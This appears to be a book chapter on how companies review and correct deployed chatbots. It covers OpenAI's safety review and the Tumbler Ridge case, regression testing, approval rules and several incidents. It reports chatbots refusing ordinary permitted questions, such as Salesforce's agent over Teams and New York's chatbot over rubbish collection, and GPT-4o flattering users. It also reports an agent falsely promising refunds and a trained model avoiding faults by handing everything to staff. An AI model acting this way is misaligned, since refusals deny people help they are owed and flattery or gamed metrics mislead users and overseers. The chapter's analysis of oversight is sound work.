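Software scans users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger, using tools that include reasoning models, lists of forbidden terms and classifiers, which sort text into categories. When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses people here because software can detect a warning sign without determining what the user meant. This is sensible because a novelist and a would-be attacker may ask for the same scene.

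The reviewer can dismiss the case as low risk, conclude that the user broke the rules, or send it on for closer examination. For serious violations, OpenAI closes the account and tries to find and close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. OpenAI further investigates a small number of cases that suggest real-world harm and assesses the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

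When a user talks about self-harm, ChatGPT is instead supposed to calm the conversation, give the number of a local crisis service and encourage the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust. An adult in danger may therefore get a helpline number without anyone at OpenAI knowing. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to their parents', software and human reviewers look for signs of acute distress. If they find any, OpenAI may alert the parents without showing them the conversation.

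Those alerts don't always arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that found they had failed to reach parents. A parent who has switched the alerts on may reasonably assume that no alert means nothing is wrong, so a missed alert can be worse than having no alerts.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a Canadian teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the messages and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

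On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP, Canada's federal police, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack.

The flag worked, and people read what it found. Accounts differ on who then decided against calling the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. Fortune (2026), drawing on the same Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the dozen employees made it themselves. A lawsuit alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*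 (2026). OpenAI responds that its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning".

This matters for anyone organising such a team. If the reviewers thought the case fell short, OpenAI needed better criteria or better training. If they recommended a referral and someone above them refused, they had done their job but lacked the authority to make the referral themselves, and more training would not have helped. The complaint is only an allegation, but it is specific, and OpenAI's internal records should show whether it is true.

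OpenAI's threshold at the time was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI may have applied the literal wording correctly, since the attack was almost eight months away. That is a strong argument against the threshold, because people can describe violence long before they have chosen a day, and a company that waits until they have chosen one may act too late.

The ban did not solve the problem either, because Van Rootselaar had a second account, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Even a ban that works stops the company from seeing whether a person it was worried about is getting worse, and if it hasn't told anyone else, nobody is watching that person.

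OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals to the police could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm representing plaintiffs. Some arithmetic supports OpenAI's caution. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's 900 million users are planning an attack, and that a very good review process reports 90 of them and wrongly reports only one in every 100,000 other users. The police would receive 90 correct reports and about 9,000 false ones, or about 100 false reports for each correct one.

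Those invented figures don't show that OpenAI was right in June 2025. By then its reviewers were looking at one account that software had flagged and a dozen employees had found worth discussing, rather than choosing from 900 million people. It would be useful to know how many other accounts looked as bad as this one and led to nothing, but OpenAI hasn't published that number.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

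On February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In the letter (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*), OpenAI said that mental-health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. It had also loosened its criteria for referring accounts, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI wrote, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, according to The Logic.

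The April document still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, but OpenAI now accepts less evidence that a risk meets that threshold. This leaves more to the judgement of whoever handles the case.

Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that Solomon then asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year. This was a good request because the review might find people who still needed attention and would show how many cases the company had already judged would be referred under the new criteria. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had obtained OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report.

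In October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about one for every 4.5 million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also didn't break the referrals down by outcome, so readers can't tell whether most were well-founded warnings or false alarms. The company plans to publish a fuller report in early 2027.

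OpenAI's child-safety figures are far more exact. It sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for suspected child abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, but no comparable rule covers a teenager's violent fantasies. Software can also often recognise known abuse images. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, points to this gap in the rules and notes that Canada and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Outside experts would have no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, but involving them would mean more strangers reading private chats.

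The October announcement also gave software more to do. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Software can act within seconds, faster than any review team, and ending a chat does much less harm than sending the police to the wrong house. But in April OpenAI had said it used human reviewers because software is poor at judging intent. The company should at least have people read a sample of the chats the software ends.

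### What reviewers can change

Judging by OpenAI's own account and the leaked documents, the powers divide roughly like this:

| | Project Lily contractor | Safety reviewer | Decided elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The conversation** | Grades it and comments | Dismisses it, finds a violation or sends it on | Whether the grade or finding stands |
| **The account** | Can't tell whose it is | Supplies the finding that leads to a ban | Appeals |
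| **Police** | No role | Can send the case on | Whether to refer it |
| **The rules for reviewers** | Follows them | Follows them | What they are |
| **The model** | Influences it through many grades | No direct influence | What to train and release |

Neither group can correct ChatGPT the way a knowledge-base editor corrects an article. A contractor's grade is one of a great many, and the contractor may never learn whether it had any effect.

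The software may fail to flag a message from someone in serious danger. If a Project Lily contractor then reads it, the separation between the two groups means the contractor has no username and can't alert anyone to that person directly. OpenAI could keep the username hidden and still give contractors a button that sends the conversation to the safety team, which could look up the account. OpenAI would also learn from each report what its automatic flags had missed.

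### Privacy against oversight

A company can't correct faults in conversations that nobody reads. Users rarely complain about flattery, so a company that relied on complaints would find very little of it. OpenAI can also learn from reading chats that its software flags novelists and misses attackers. But these chats can be private, since people tell chatbots things they have told no one else and sometimes ask them to keep a secret.

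If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, they would read 250,000 a week. Even if ChatGPT's 900 million users had only one conversation each that week, the contractors would read just one in 3,600, which is a very small sample for oversight. The conflict is therefore smaller than it seems for any one user, whose chat will almost certainly stay unread that week, but larger in total, because the contractors would read 13 million conversations a year.

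Giving users a choice is right, but it changes which conversations reviewers see. People who opt out are probably more careful about privacy and may be discussing their health or their clients. If they all opt out, the company will know least about how its chatbot handles the most delicate subjects. Anthropic's arrangement, where users have to switch review on, respects privacy better but probably makes this problem worse. A company could partly fill the gap by asking volunteers to share conversations on those subjects, after telling them exactly who will read the conversations.

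Users can't be given the same choice about safety review, since someone planning an attack would opt out. Limiting who reads a chat and what happens next would protect them better. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues for openness over more reports to the police. Publishing the criteria, the number of accounts reviewed and the outcomes of referrals would let outsiders judge the system without reading anyone's messages. But publishing this information would not have warned the police about Van Rootselaar, so it can't replace a workable threshold for referrals.

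The courts may now decide how much of this is voluntary. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*), and victims and their families have sued too. On December 7 OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases. It argues that it doesn't share a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*).

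OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company offers these figures as evidence that the chatbot behaved well, and perhaps it did. But unless a refusal also alerts a person to the account, the software can refuse a user 1,800 times without anyone asking why that user keeps trying.

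A ruling against OpenAI could lead companies to read more of their users' chats or fewer. If a company is liable only for dangers its staff knew about, its easiest defence is to have staff read fewer chats. A law that required a reasonable level of review, and not only reports of what reviewers find, would remove that incentive.

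## Turning a found fault into a fix

After the furniture shop's reviewers find that the agent has been refusing valid returns, the knowledge-base editor rewrites the returns article to begin, "You can return any item within 30 days." A week later, a customer changes their mind about a sofa built to their measurements, and the agent promises a full refund. The rewrite has caused a new error, because the shop's policy forbids refunds on made-to-order furniture unless it is faulty.

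Before anyone looks for the cause, the shop has to deal with the promise. A manager decides whether to honour it, and a reviewer searches recent conversations for other customers who received the same one. Until it fixes the cause, the shop can also have the agent hand every question about returning made-to-order furniture to a person. This takes some staff time but prevents more such promises.

### Finding the cause

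The best place to start is the record of what the model received before it answered.

| What the record shows | Likely cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The returns article covers "any item", and another article excludes made-to-order furniture | Contradictory articles | Correct the returns article |
| A correct article exists, but the search didn't find it | Wrong lookup | Adjust the search |
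| An instruction tells the agent to offer unhappy customers a refund | System prompt | Rewrite the instruction |
| The order system lists the sofa as a standard model | Faulty tool or bad data | Repair the order system |
| The model received the right rule and the right order, and promised the refund anyway | The model | Reword the rule, have software block such refunds, or change the model |

More than one row can apply. In this case the articles contradict each other, and the search found only the wrong one.

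Staff can test a suspected cause as Keeta does, by changing one thing and rerunning the conversation, but a single rerun proves little. As *Chronicle* (2026) explains, a model can answer the same message differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and the data its tools read may have changed since the fault. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), 16% of failed attempts succeeded when the researchers reran them without repairing anything.

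Suppose the agent makes the false promise in 30% of runs. If the shop tries a fix that doesn't work and reruns the conversation three times, it still has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no fault. The shop would need 29 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the fault now occurs in fewer than 10% of runs, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

*Chronicle* deals with the changing data by replaying the tools' recorded answers and rerunning only the repaired part. The model therefore receives the sofa order as it was on the day of the promise. The method is promising, but *Chronicle* tests it on only six recorded failures.

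### Choosing the smallest change

For the sofa, the editor only needs to add a sentence to the returns article: "You can return made-to-order furniture only if it is faulty." The new sentence affects only conversations in which the search finds that article.

A manager who has just refunded an expensive sofa may want to add "Never promise a refund on made-to-order furniture" to the system prompt. But the model receives that prompt in every conversation, so when a made-to-order sofa arrives with a broken frame, the agent may refuse a refund that the shop owes.

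Salesforce made a mistake like this with the agent on its own help site. After the agent recommended a competitor's product, staff told it not to discuss competitors, according to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*. The agent then refused to help a customer connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams, because Microsoft is a competitor. Staff replaced the ban with an instruction to "act in the best interest of Salesforce".

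The new instruction allows for questions about Teams, but it is much harder to test because reviewers may disagree about what is best for Salesforce. At the furniture shop, an agent with a similar instruction might decide that refusing valid refunds is in the shop's interest.

Harmless-looking additions to a prompt can also do damage. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small models. Stricter format instructions helped both models extract data, but some general rules made them worse at answering from documents with correct citations. In the worst case, adding the rules to the user's message cut one model's passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. The models date from 2024 and current ones would probably do better, but the result is still a good reason to test tasks that a change was never meant to affect.

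*Instruction Bleed* (2026) recommends doing this whenever a company adds a block of instructions to a prompt, because the new block can alter how the model follows the old ones. None of the systems it discusses did so.

### Daily correction at Salesforce

Salesforce sells the software behind its help agent, so its account is partly an advertisement, but it is unusually specific about early mistakes. The agent started in autumn 2024 with 10% of logged-in users and had fewer than 150 conversations in its first week, few enough for staff to review by hand. Emily Winslow, a director on the team, spent hours a day reading transcripts in the early weeks.

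When customers asked about "live chat", which is also the name of a service, the agent treated this as a request to speak to a person. It couldn't answer developers' technical questions because nobody had given it the technical documentation. It answered a question about a recent update using release notes from 2018. Staff blamed that error on having too many articles about the same thing. The agent also sounded like a manual, and Salesforce later hired a conversation designer to work on its tone.

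Much of the daily work was therefore rewriting instructions and tidying articles. Support staff who dealt directly with customers also analysed poor answers and suggested improvements, which is sensible because they know what a good answer looks like.

Salesforce cleared out old articles by using software agents to sort through them and deleting any that nobody had used for a year. This would remove the 2018 release notes, but could also remove the only article about a rare fault. Hiding unused articles from the agent's search would be safer, since an editor could restore one that turned out to matter.

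A few weeks after launch, chief executive Marc Benioff told the team it was being too conservative, and the team replaced extensive testing and gradual releases with rapid changes. By the following summer the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week, too many for anyone to read by hand. Faster changes fix known faults sooner, but they leave less time to notice when a correction causes a new fault, as when a ban on competitors blocked questions about Teams. Salesforce doesn't report how many of its corrections did this.

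### Running the regression test

A regression test reruns stored conversations after every change to check that nothing that worked has broken. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run each time. For the sofa, the shop should store at least these four:

| Customer's situation | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Made-to-order sofa, changed their mind | No refund |
| Made-to-order sofa, broken frame | Refund |
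| Standard sofa, day 20 | Refund |
| Standard sofa, day 35, changed their mind | No refund |

The manager's ban would pass the first case but fail the second. The editor's original rewrite would have passed the third and fourth cases but failed the first, so the shop could have caught the mistake before any customer saw it.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the test after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the search, and after "major updates" to the documents. The shop should also run it after every change to an article on refunds, even a minor one, because a single sentence caused the fault with the sofa.

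The test should check what the agent decides rather than its exact words. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) tested agents that update their own procedures. Checks that compared answers with stored text did well on the original requests, but their pass rate fell by 26.2 points on reworded requests and similar tests. The pass rate of checks that looked for required behaviour fell by only 5.8 points.

Stored answers also go out of date. If the shop kept a conversation from when it allowed returns for only 14 days, in which the agent correctly refused one on day 20, the test would now fail an agent for correctly accepting that return. When *Self-Regression-Test* recorded faulty outputs as if they were correct, its test blocked 31% of correct repairs. Retiring the bad expected outputs reduced this to 8%. Somebody at the shop therefore has to maintain the test as well as the articles.

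Even a good test raises false alarms. Suppose the shop stores 150 conversations, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right in one run is

0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

If the shop insisted on a perfect result, it would reject a harmless change nearly four times out of five. A better rule is to rerun each failed conversation several times with the old and new versions, and block the change if the new one fails more often.

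### Releasing the repair and rolling it back

The shop could now give the repaired agent to 5% of customers and compare their conversations with everyone else's. If the change has broken the order lookup, the shop will probably notice within hours, while most customers still have the old version.

A small release is much less useful for checking the sofa fix itself. If customers ask 200 questions a month about returning made-to-order furniture, only about one every three days will reach the new version. The shop has to rely on the regression test, and then have a reviewer read all of these conversations, about 100, in the first couple of weeks after the full release.

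Before the release, the manager should decide what would trigger a rollback, such as a certain rise in complaints or in wrongly refused refunds. Agreeing on this is easier before anyone has announced that the repair worked.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version. To do this properly, the shop has to save the system prompt, articles, search settings and model version together, because an old prompt with new articles may be an untested combination. The earlier version can have its own faults. If the shop goes back to the returns article from two weeks ago, the agent will stop promising refunds on made-to-order sofas but will again refuse valid returns on day 20. A rollback also doesn't cancel promises the agent has already made to customers.

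### Who may approve a change

A change to one fact and a change of model need different approval. The shop might arrange it like this:

| Change | Who makes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an article | Knowledge-base editor | Whoever is responsible for the policy, such as the returns manager |
| Change the system prompt | Conversation designer | A second designer, after the regression test |
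| Change the search | Developer | Manager who owns the agent, after the regression test |
| Let the agent refund larger amounts | Developer | Manager who owns the agent, and the finance department |
| Replace the model | Developer or vendor | Manager who owns the agent, after the regression test and a small release |
| Pause the agent or roll it back | Anyone on duty | Nobody beforehand |

The editor can write a clear sentence about made-to-order furniture, but the returns manager knows whether it is true. Supervisors should be able to pause the agent without permission. An unnecessary pause usually means an hour of longer queues, but if a supervisor has to wait for a manager, the agent may repeat the same false promise all evening.

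Approval rules work only if staff can't skip them. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed it after users complained.

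In May 2025, Grok began producing theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that had bypassed its review process. VentureBeat reports that the company promised to publish its prompts, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and prevent employees from changing a prompt without review. The last promise is the most important, because employees can bypass a review process that the software doesn't enforce. The software should refuse to publish a change until a second person has approved it.

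### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways beforehand, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released it anyway.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal, and users sometimes reward a model for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

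OpenAI's automated test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the small group liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to rely on the favourable figures rather than the testers' impressions.

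Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes a clearer warning. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Four employees said users of the new version were also more likely to come back each day. If the Times account is right, OpenAI had more than a vague feeling to go on, and its testers had identified a fault that an A/B test was bound to miss, because a test that measures what users like can't detect whether it is bad for them.

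The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did well to make a quick, partial repair before the slower, fuller one.

The testers were concerned about the right problem before release, and the company could reverse the update within days. But the testers couldn't stop the release, so hundreds of millions of users got the update before the concern had any effect.

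One argument against giving testers a veto is that experienced people can probably find something slightly off in most updates, so one person's taste could block a real improvement. A temporary hold would avoid much of this problem. Any tester could stop a release for a few days while colleagues wrote test conversations for the suspected fault, and a named manager would then have to decide in writing whether to release the update. OpenAI could have built such a test for flattery, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

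OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would change its training methods and system prompts. These are substantial changes, but they don't give the testers themselves the power to veto or hold a launch, so whoever overruled them in April could presumably do so again.

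The rollback was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was still too flattering. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August. The usage figures that had outweighed the testers' concerns in April still mattered a great deal to the company. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

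### New York's chatbot

New York City took far longer to withdraw its chatbot for business owners. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) announced the pilot on October 16, 2023, though city auditors date the launch to September. In late March 2024, two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law, for example by telling them they could take a share of their workers' tips.

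Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small businesses, told a panel that an error like a recent one by Air Canada's chatbot "can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024). When the city's own chatbot was later found to be telling businesses to break the law, Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems and kept it online (Offenhartz, Associated Press, 2024). The city added more prominent warnings telling users to check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice, but THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot still gave illegal advice after that.

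A warning may protect a careful business owner, but it doesn't help a waiter whose employer follows the chatbot's advice and takes their tips, because the waiter never sees the warning.

The city later improved some answers and seems to have limited what the chatbot would discuss. In March 2025, with the chatbot's accuracy still in doubt, the city expanded it from business questions to all city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot was refusing questions it should have answered, such as those about rubbish collection and business licences, because it said it covered only city government topics. The earlier limits may have caused these refusals, much as Salesforce's ban blocked questions about Teams. The chatbot also answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year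 old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old".

People were reviewing the chatbot throughout this period. The city's technology office produced weekly reports that listed faults by priority. It told the auditors that accuracy was above 95%, but when the auditors divided by the number of questions asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office also put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 50 of the 70 people who clicked thumbs up or down were unhappy. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives roughly the office's figure, but counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and got 71%, which could overstate dissatisfaction if unhappy users are more likely to click.

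The auditors recommended structured testing to find faults. The office disagreed, saying it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It had no plans to take the chatbot out of its trial phase.

A change of mayor finally led the city to close the chatbot. A member of the incoming mayor's transition team read the news reports and suggested cutting it to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, 2026, about 22 months after the first report of illegal advice. It had been online for more than two years.

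Within days, the city could have stopped the chatbot from answering questions about employment and housing law and sent those users to its ordinary web pages, though it could reasonably argue that most of the answers were useful and that a trial is meant to reveal faults. Staff could find plenty of faults in the weekly reports to fix one by one, but apparently nobody who read the reports was required to ask whether the chatbot should still be running.

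### How much of the correction software can do

Keeta, the food-delivery company whose inspection system finds faults in its agent's conversations, now also uses software for much of the repair work. It wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which ran the agent, with a smaller model of its own that it could keep improving. Jiang and colleagues describe how the smaller model learned from its own faults over five rounds.

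The cause of a confirmed fault determines what happens next. Staff repair bad procedures, prompts and tools, while the model's mistakes become training material. In one Keeta conversation, a customer asked about a dessert order, and the agent kept showing an order from a different shop, even after the customer corrected it. A tool had also kept returning the wrong order, so training the model to work around the problem would have left the tool broken.

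When the model is at fault, software cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision. A model from another company then writes the smallest correction that the agent could have justified with the information it had at that point. The correction must then pass an independent check.

Keeta gives a frozen copy of its model the correction and the diagnosis. The model in training gets only the original conversation and answers it again. Training then moves its word choices towards words to which the frozen copy assigns a high probability. This method matters because each round has few examples. The fifth used 280 corrections, and when the researchers trained the model to imitate them directly, it broke down and called tools endlessly.

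A third method trained the model to prefer the corrections over its original mistakes. The resulting model handed customers to a person in its first reply. Only 1.88% of its conversations contained a confirmed fault, because it did so little, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. A company that tracked only the fault rate might have released it.

Each new version runs through a fixed set of 559 simulated cases that software builds from the latest procedures. The test checks whether a refund went through in the simulated order system, whatever the agent told the customer. The inspection system then looks for faults in the same conversations. A version qualifies if the average of its pass rate and its fault-free rate is at least as high as the current version's. A qualifying version then serves some real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person approves or refuses the release.

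| Version | Simulated cases passed | Simulated conversations with a confirmed fault | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.57 points |
| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.02 |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.87 |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.13 |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.34 |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | |

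By the last round, the model's fault rate was less than half that of GPT-5.4. Customers were about equally satisfied with the two, and the small leads in rounds 4 and 5 could easily be due to chance. Keeta's engineers also repaired the surrounding software between rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone. The results are still impressive for eleven weeks of live use. Keeta estimates that replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%, not counting research or extra staff.

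In the first round, the new version did better than its predecessor on both simulated measures, but its satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 nearly doubled. Ratings were sparse then, so the change may be noise. Still, a manager who saw only the simulated results would have expected customers to be happier.

The average can also hide new faults. Between rounds 4 and 5, the number of conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 23 to 11, while the number of passes fell from 532 to 526. The change may be worthwhile, but the new version failed at least six cases that the old one had passed. The person who approves the release should see those cases, since a missing refund is much more serious than a clumsy explanation.

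People at Keeta therefore still write the rules, repair everything outside the model, review some of the cases the software can't settle, and approve releases. The contradictory articles about the sofa would go to a person. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the software identifies the right cause. If it picks the wrong one, the effects of a bad article could end up in the model's training.

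Software has trouble choosing the right cause. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent with 114 simulated telecom support tasks, 83 of which the agent had failed. People had prepared five possible changes, such as an extra instruction or a different version of the policy text. A language model that read the full record picked a helpful change for 41% of the failures, barely better than the 37% expected from choosing at random.

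The researchers' own method picked a helpful change for 81%, after learning from 5,280 trial runs of different combinations. Its changes repaired 63% of the failed tasks and broke one of the 31 that had worked. The language model's changes repaired 36% and broke six. Each change applied to only one task, whereas a change to the shop's returns article would affect every customer who asked about returns.

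The trial runs also show why testing each change separately isn't enough. A change altered the outcome 11% of the time when made alone and 31% of the time when made on top of other changes. OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-4o, where each change had looked fine on its own.

Software can also decide whether to keep a change. The system in *Self-Regression-Test* judged 600 deliberate edits, half of them harmful. It let through 11% of the harmful ones and wrongly reversed 8% of the rest. Among updates that agents proposed in ordinary use, 38% were harmful. If the system missed 11% of those too, it would let through about four harmful updates per 100 proposals. The number could be higher, because the ordinary updates proved harder to judge than the deliberate edits. That error rate may be acceptable for the wording of a greeting, but a person should still approve changes to refunds.

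The automated debugger in *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) may make small repairs to code, but it must ask a person before changing a database or an outside service's settings. It must also reproduce the fault before the repair and show that it is gone afterwards, or report that it hasn't checked. These rules exist only in the debugger's prompt, and nothing in the software enforces them. A company that wants a person to approve database changes should withhold the debugger's access to the database until that person agrees.

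## How many people the work takes

The company has to pay the person who approves a database change, and everyone else who takes over conversations, reads transcripts or corrects articles. To estimate how many people it needs, it can multiply the number of conversations in each task by the minutes each one takes, add up the tasks, and divide by the share of paid time that staff actually spend on them:

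paid hours = (*n*₁*t*₁ + *n*₂*t*₂ + …) / (60 × *p*).

Here *n* is the number of conversations in a task, *t* is the minutes each one takes, and *p* is the productive share of paid time. The rest of paid time goes to breaks, holidays, training and waiting for the next customer.

### A worked example

Suppose that one in five of the example agent's 100,000 monthly conversations escalates, and that reviewers read a random 2% of all conversations plus everything the AI judge flags.

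| Task | Conversations | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing escalated conversations | 20,000 | 10 | 3,333 |
| Reading the random sample | 2,000 | 4 | 133 |
| Checking the judge's flags | 2,088 | 3 | 104 |
| Total | | | 3,570 |

Review takes 237 hours, about 7% of the total. If 70% of paid time is productive and a full-time worker is paid for 160 hours a month, the company needs about 32 people, two of them reviewers. Without the agent, handling every conversation at 8 minutes each would take 13,333 hours, or about 119 people.

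Escalated conversations get ten minutes instead of eight because the worker has to catch up and the problems are often harder. On Taobao, chats handed from the agent to a worker lasted 20% to 25% longer, on average, than similar chats a person handled throughout. Comm100, which sells chat software, reports that its clients' human chats averaged 8 minutes 50 seconds for a second year while AI took over the quick questions. It infers that staff now get harder problems, but the average would also stay the same if the mix of questions had hardly changed.

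Workers can handle several text chats at once, which phone staff can't do with calls, so the length of a chat overstates the time a worker spends on it. According to Wang and colleagues, Taobao workers had about three chats open at once and were active for only 248 of the average chat's 462 seconds. If the same proportion applied to escalated chats in the example, the total would fall from 3,570 hours to about 2,030.

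### Which assumption matters most

The table shows the total after halving or doubling one assumption and leaving the others alone.

| Assumption | Total hours if halved | Total hours if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of conversations escalate | 1,900 | 6,900 |
| An escalated conversation takes 10 minutes | 1,900 | 6,900 |
| Reviewers read a random 2% | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| The judge wrongly flags 2% of good conversations | 3,520 | 3,670 |

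The result depends on the share of work that escalates, which is also the harder of the two assumptions to predict. Intercom says its agents can handle 50 to 70% of the work, which would leave 30 to 50% for people. On Taobao, 65% of supervised chats reached a worker. At that rate, the company in the example would need about 11,070 hours, only 17% fewer than with no agent. If about 79% escalated, the agent would save no hours.

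The example's 73% cut in human work is rather optimistic. T-Tech's randomised comparison found a 39% cut in the time workers spent on each customer. A company can get a reliable forecast by running the agent on a small share of its customers, counting the escalations and measuring how long they take.

The formula also assumes that customers ask the same number of questions whatever the company does. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its mathematical model, the company chooses how many staff to employ, how much to spend on training a chatbot, and how long staff should try to solve a problem before passing it to an expert. Customers then decide which service to use. Adding a chatbot doesn't always reduce the number of staff in this model, because sometimes the company does better by keeping them and letting them spend longer with each customer.

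### Work that does not follow the number of conversations

Correcting an agent takes about the same effort whether 5,000 or 500,000 customers use it. Dada and colleagues interviewed managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support desks for universities. Its clients pay a fixed cost to develop a chatbot and a little to maintain it, and it can then answer a virtually unlimited number of questions.

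What increases the work is the number of products, languages and changes. Suppose the furniture shop changes 40 policies or products a month and serves customers in three languages. Each change takes an hour of writing per language and two hours of testing and approval, so the shop needs

40 × (3 × 1 + 2) = 200 hours.

Adding two languages would raise this to 280 hours, even if hardly anyone used them. Doubling the number of conversations would add no hours, except for work on any extra faults that more customers might uncover.

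Small companies need more staff time per conversation, because some of the work doesn't shrink in proportion to volume. At 5,000 conversations a month, escalations take only 167 hours, but changes still take 200. The review sample shouldn't shrink in proportion either, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on how many conversations reviewers read, rather than the percentage. A 2% sample of 5,000 is 100 conversations, too few to learn much from. A company with a million conversations doesn't need to read 20,000 of them to estimate how often a common fault occurs.

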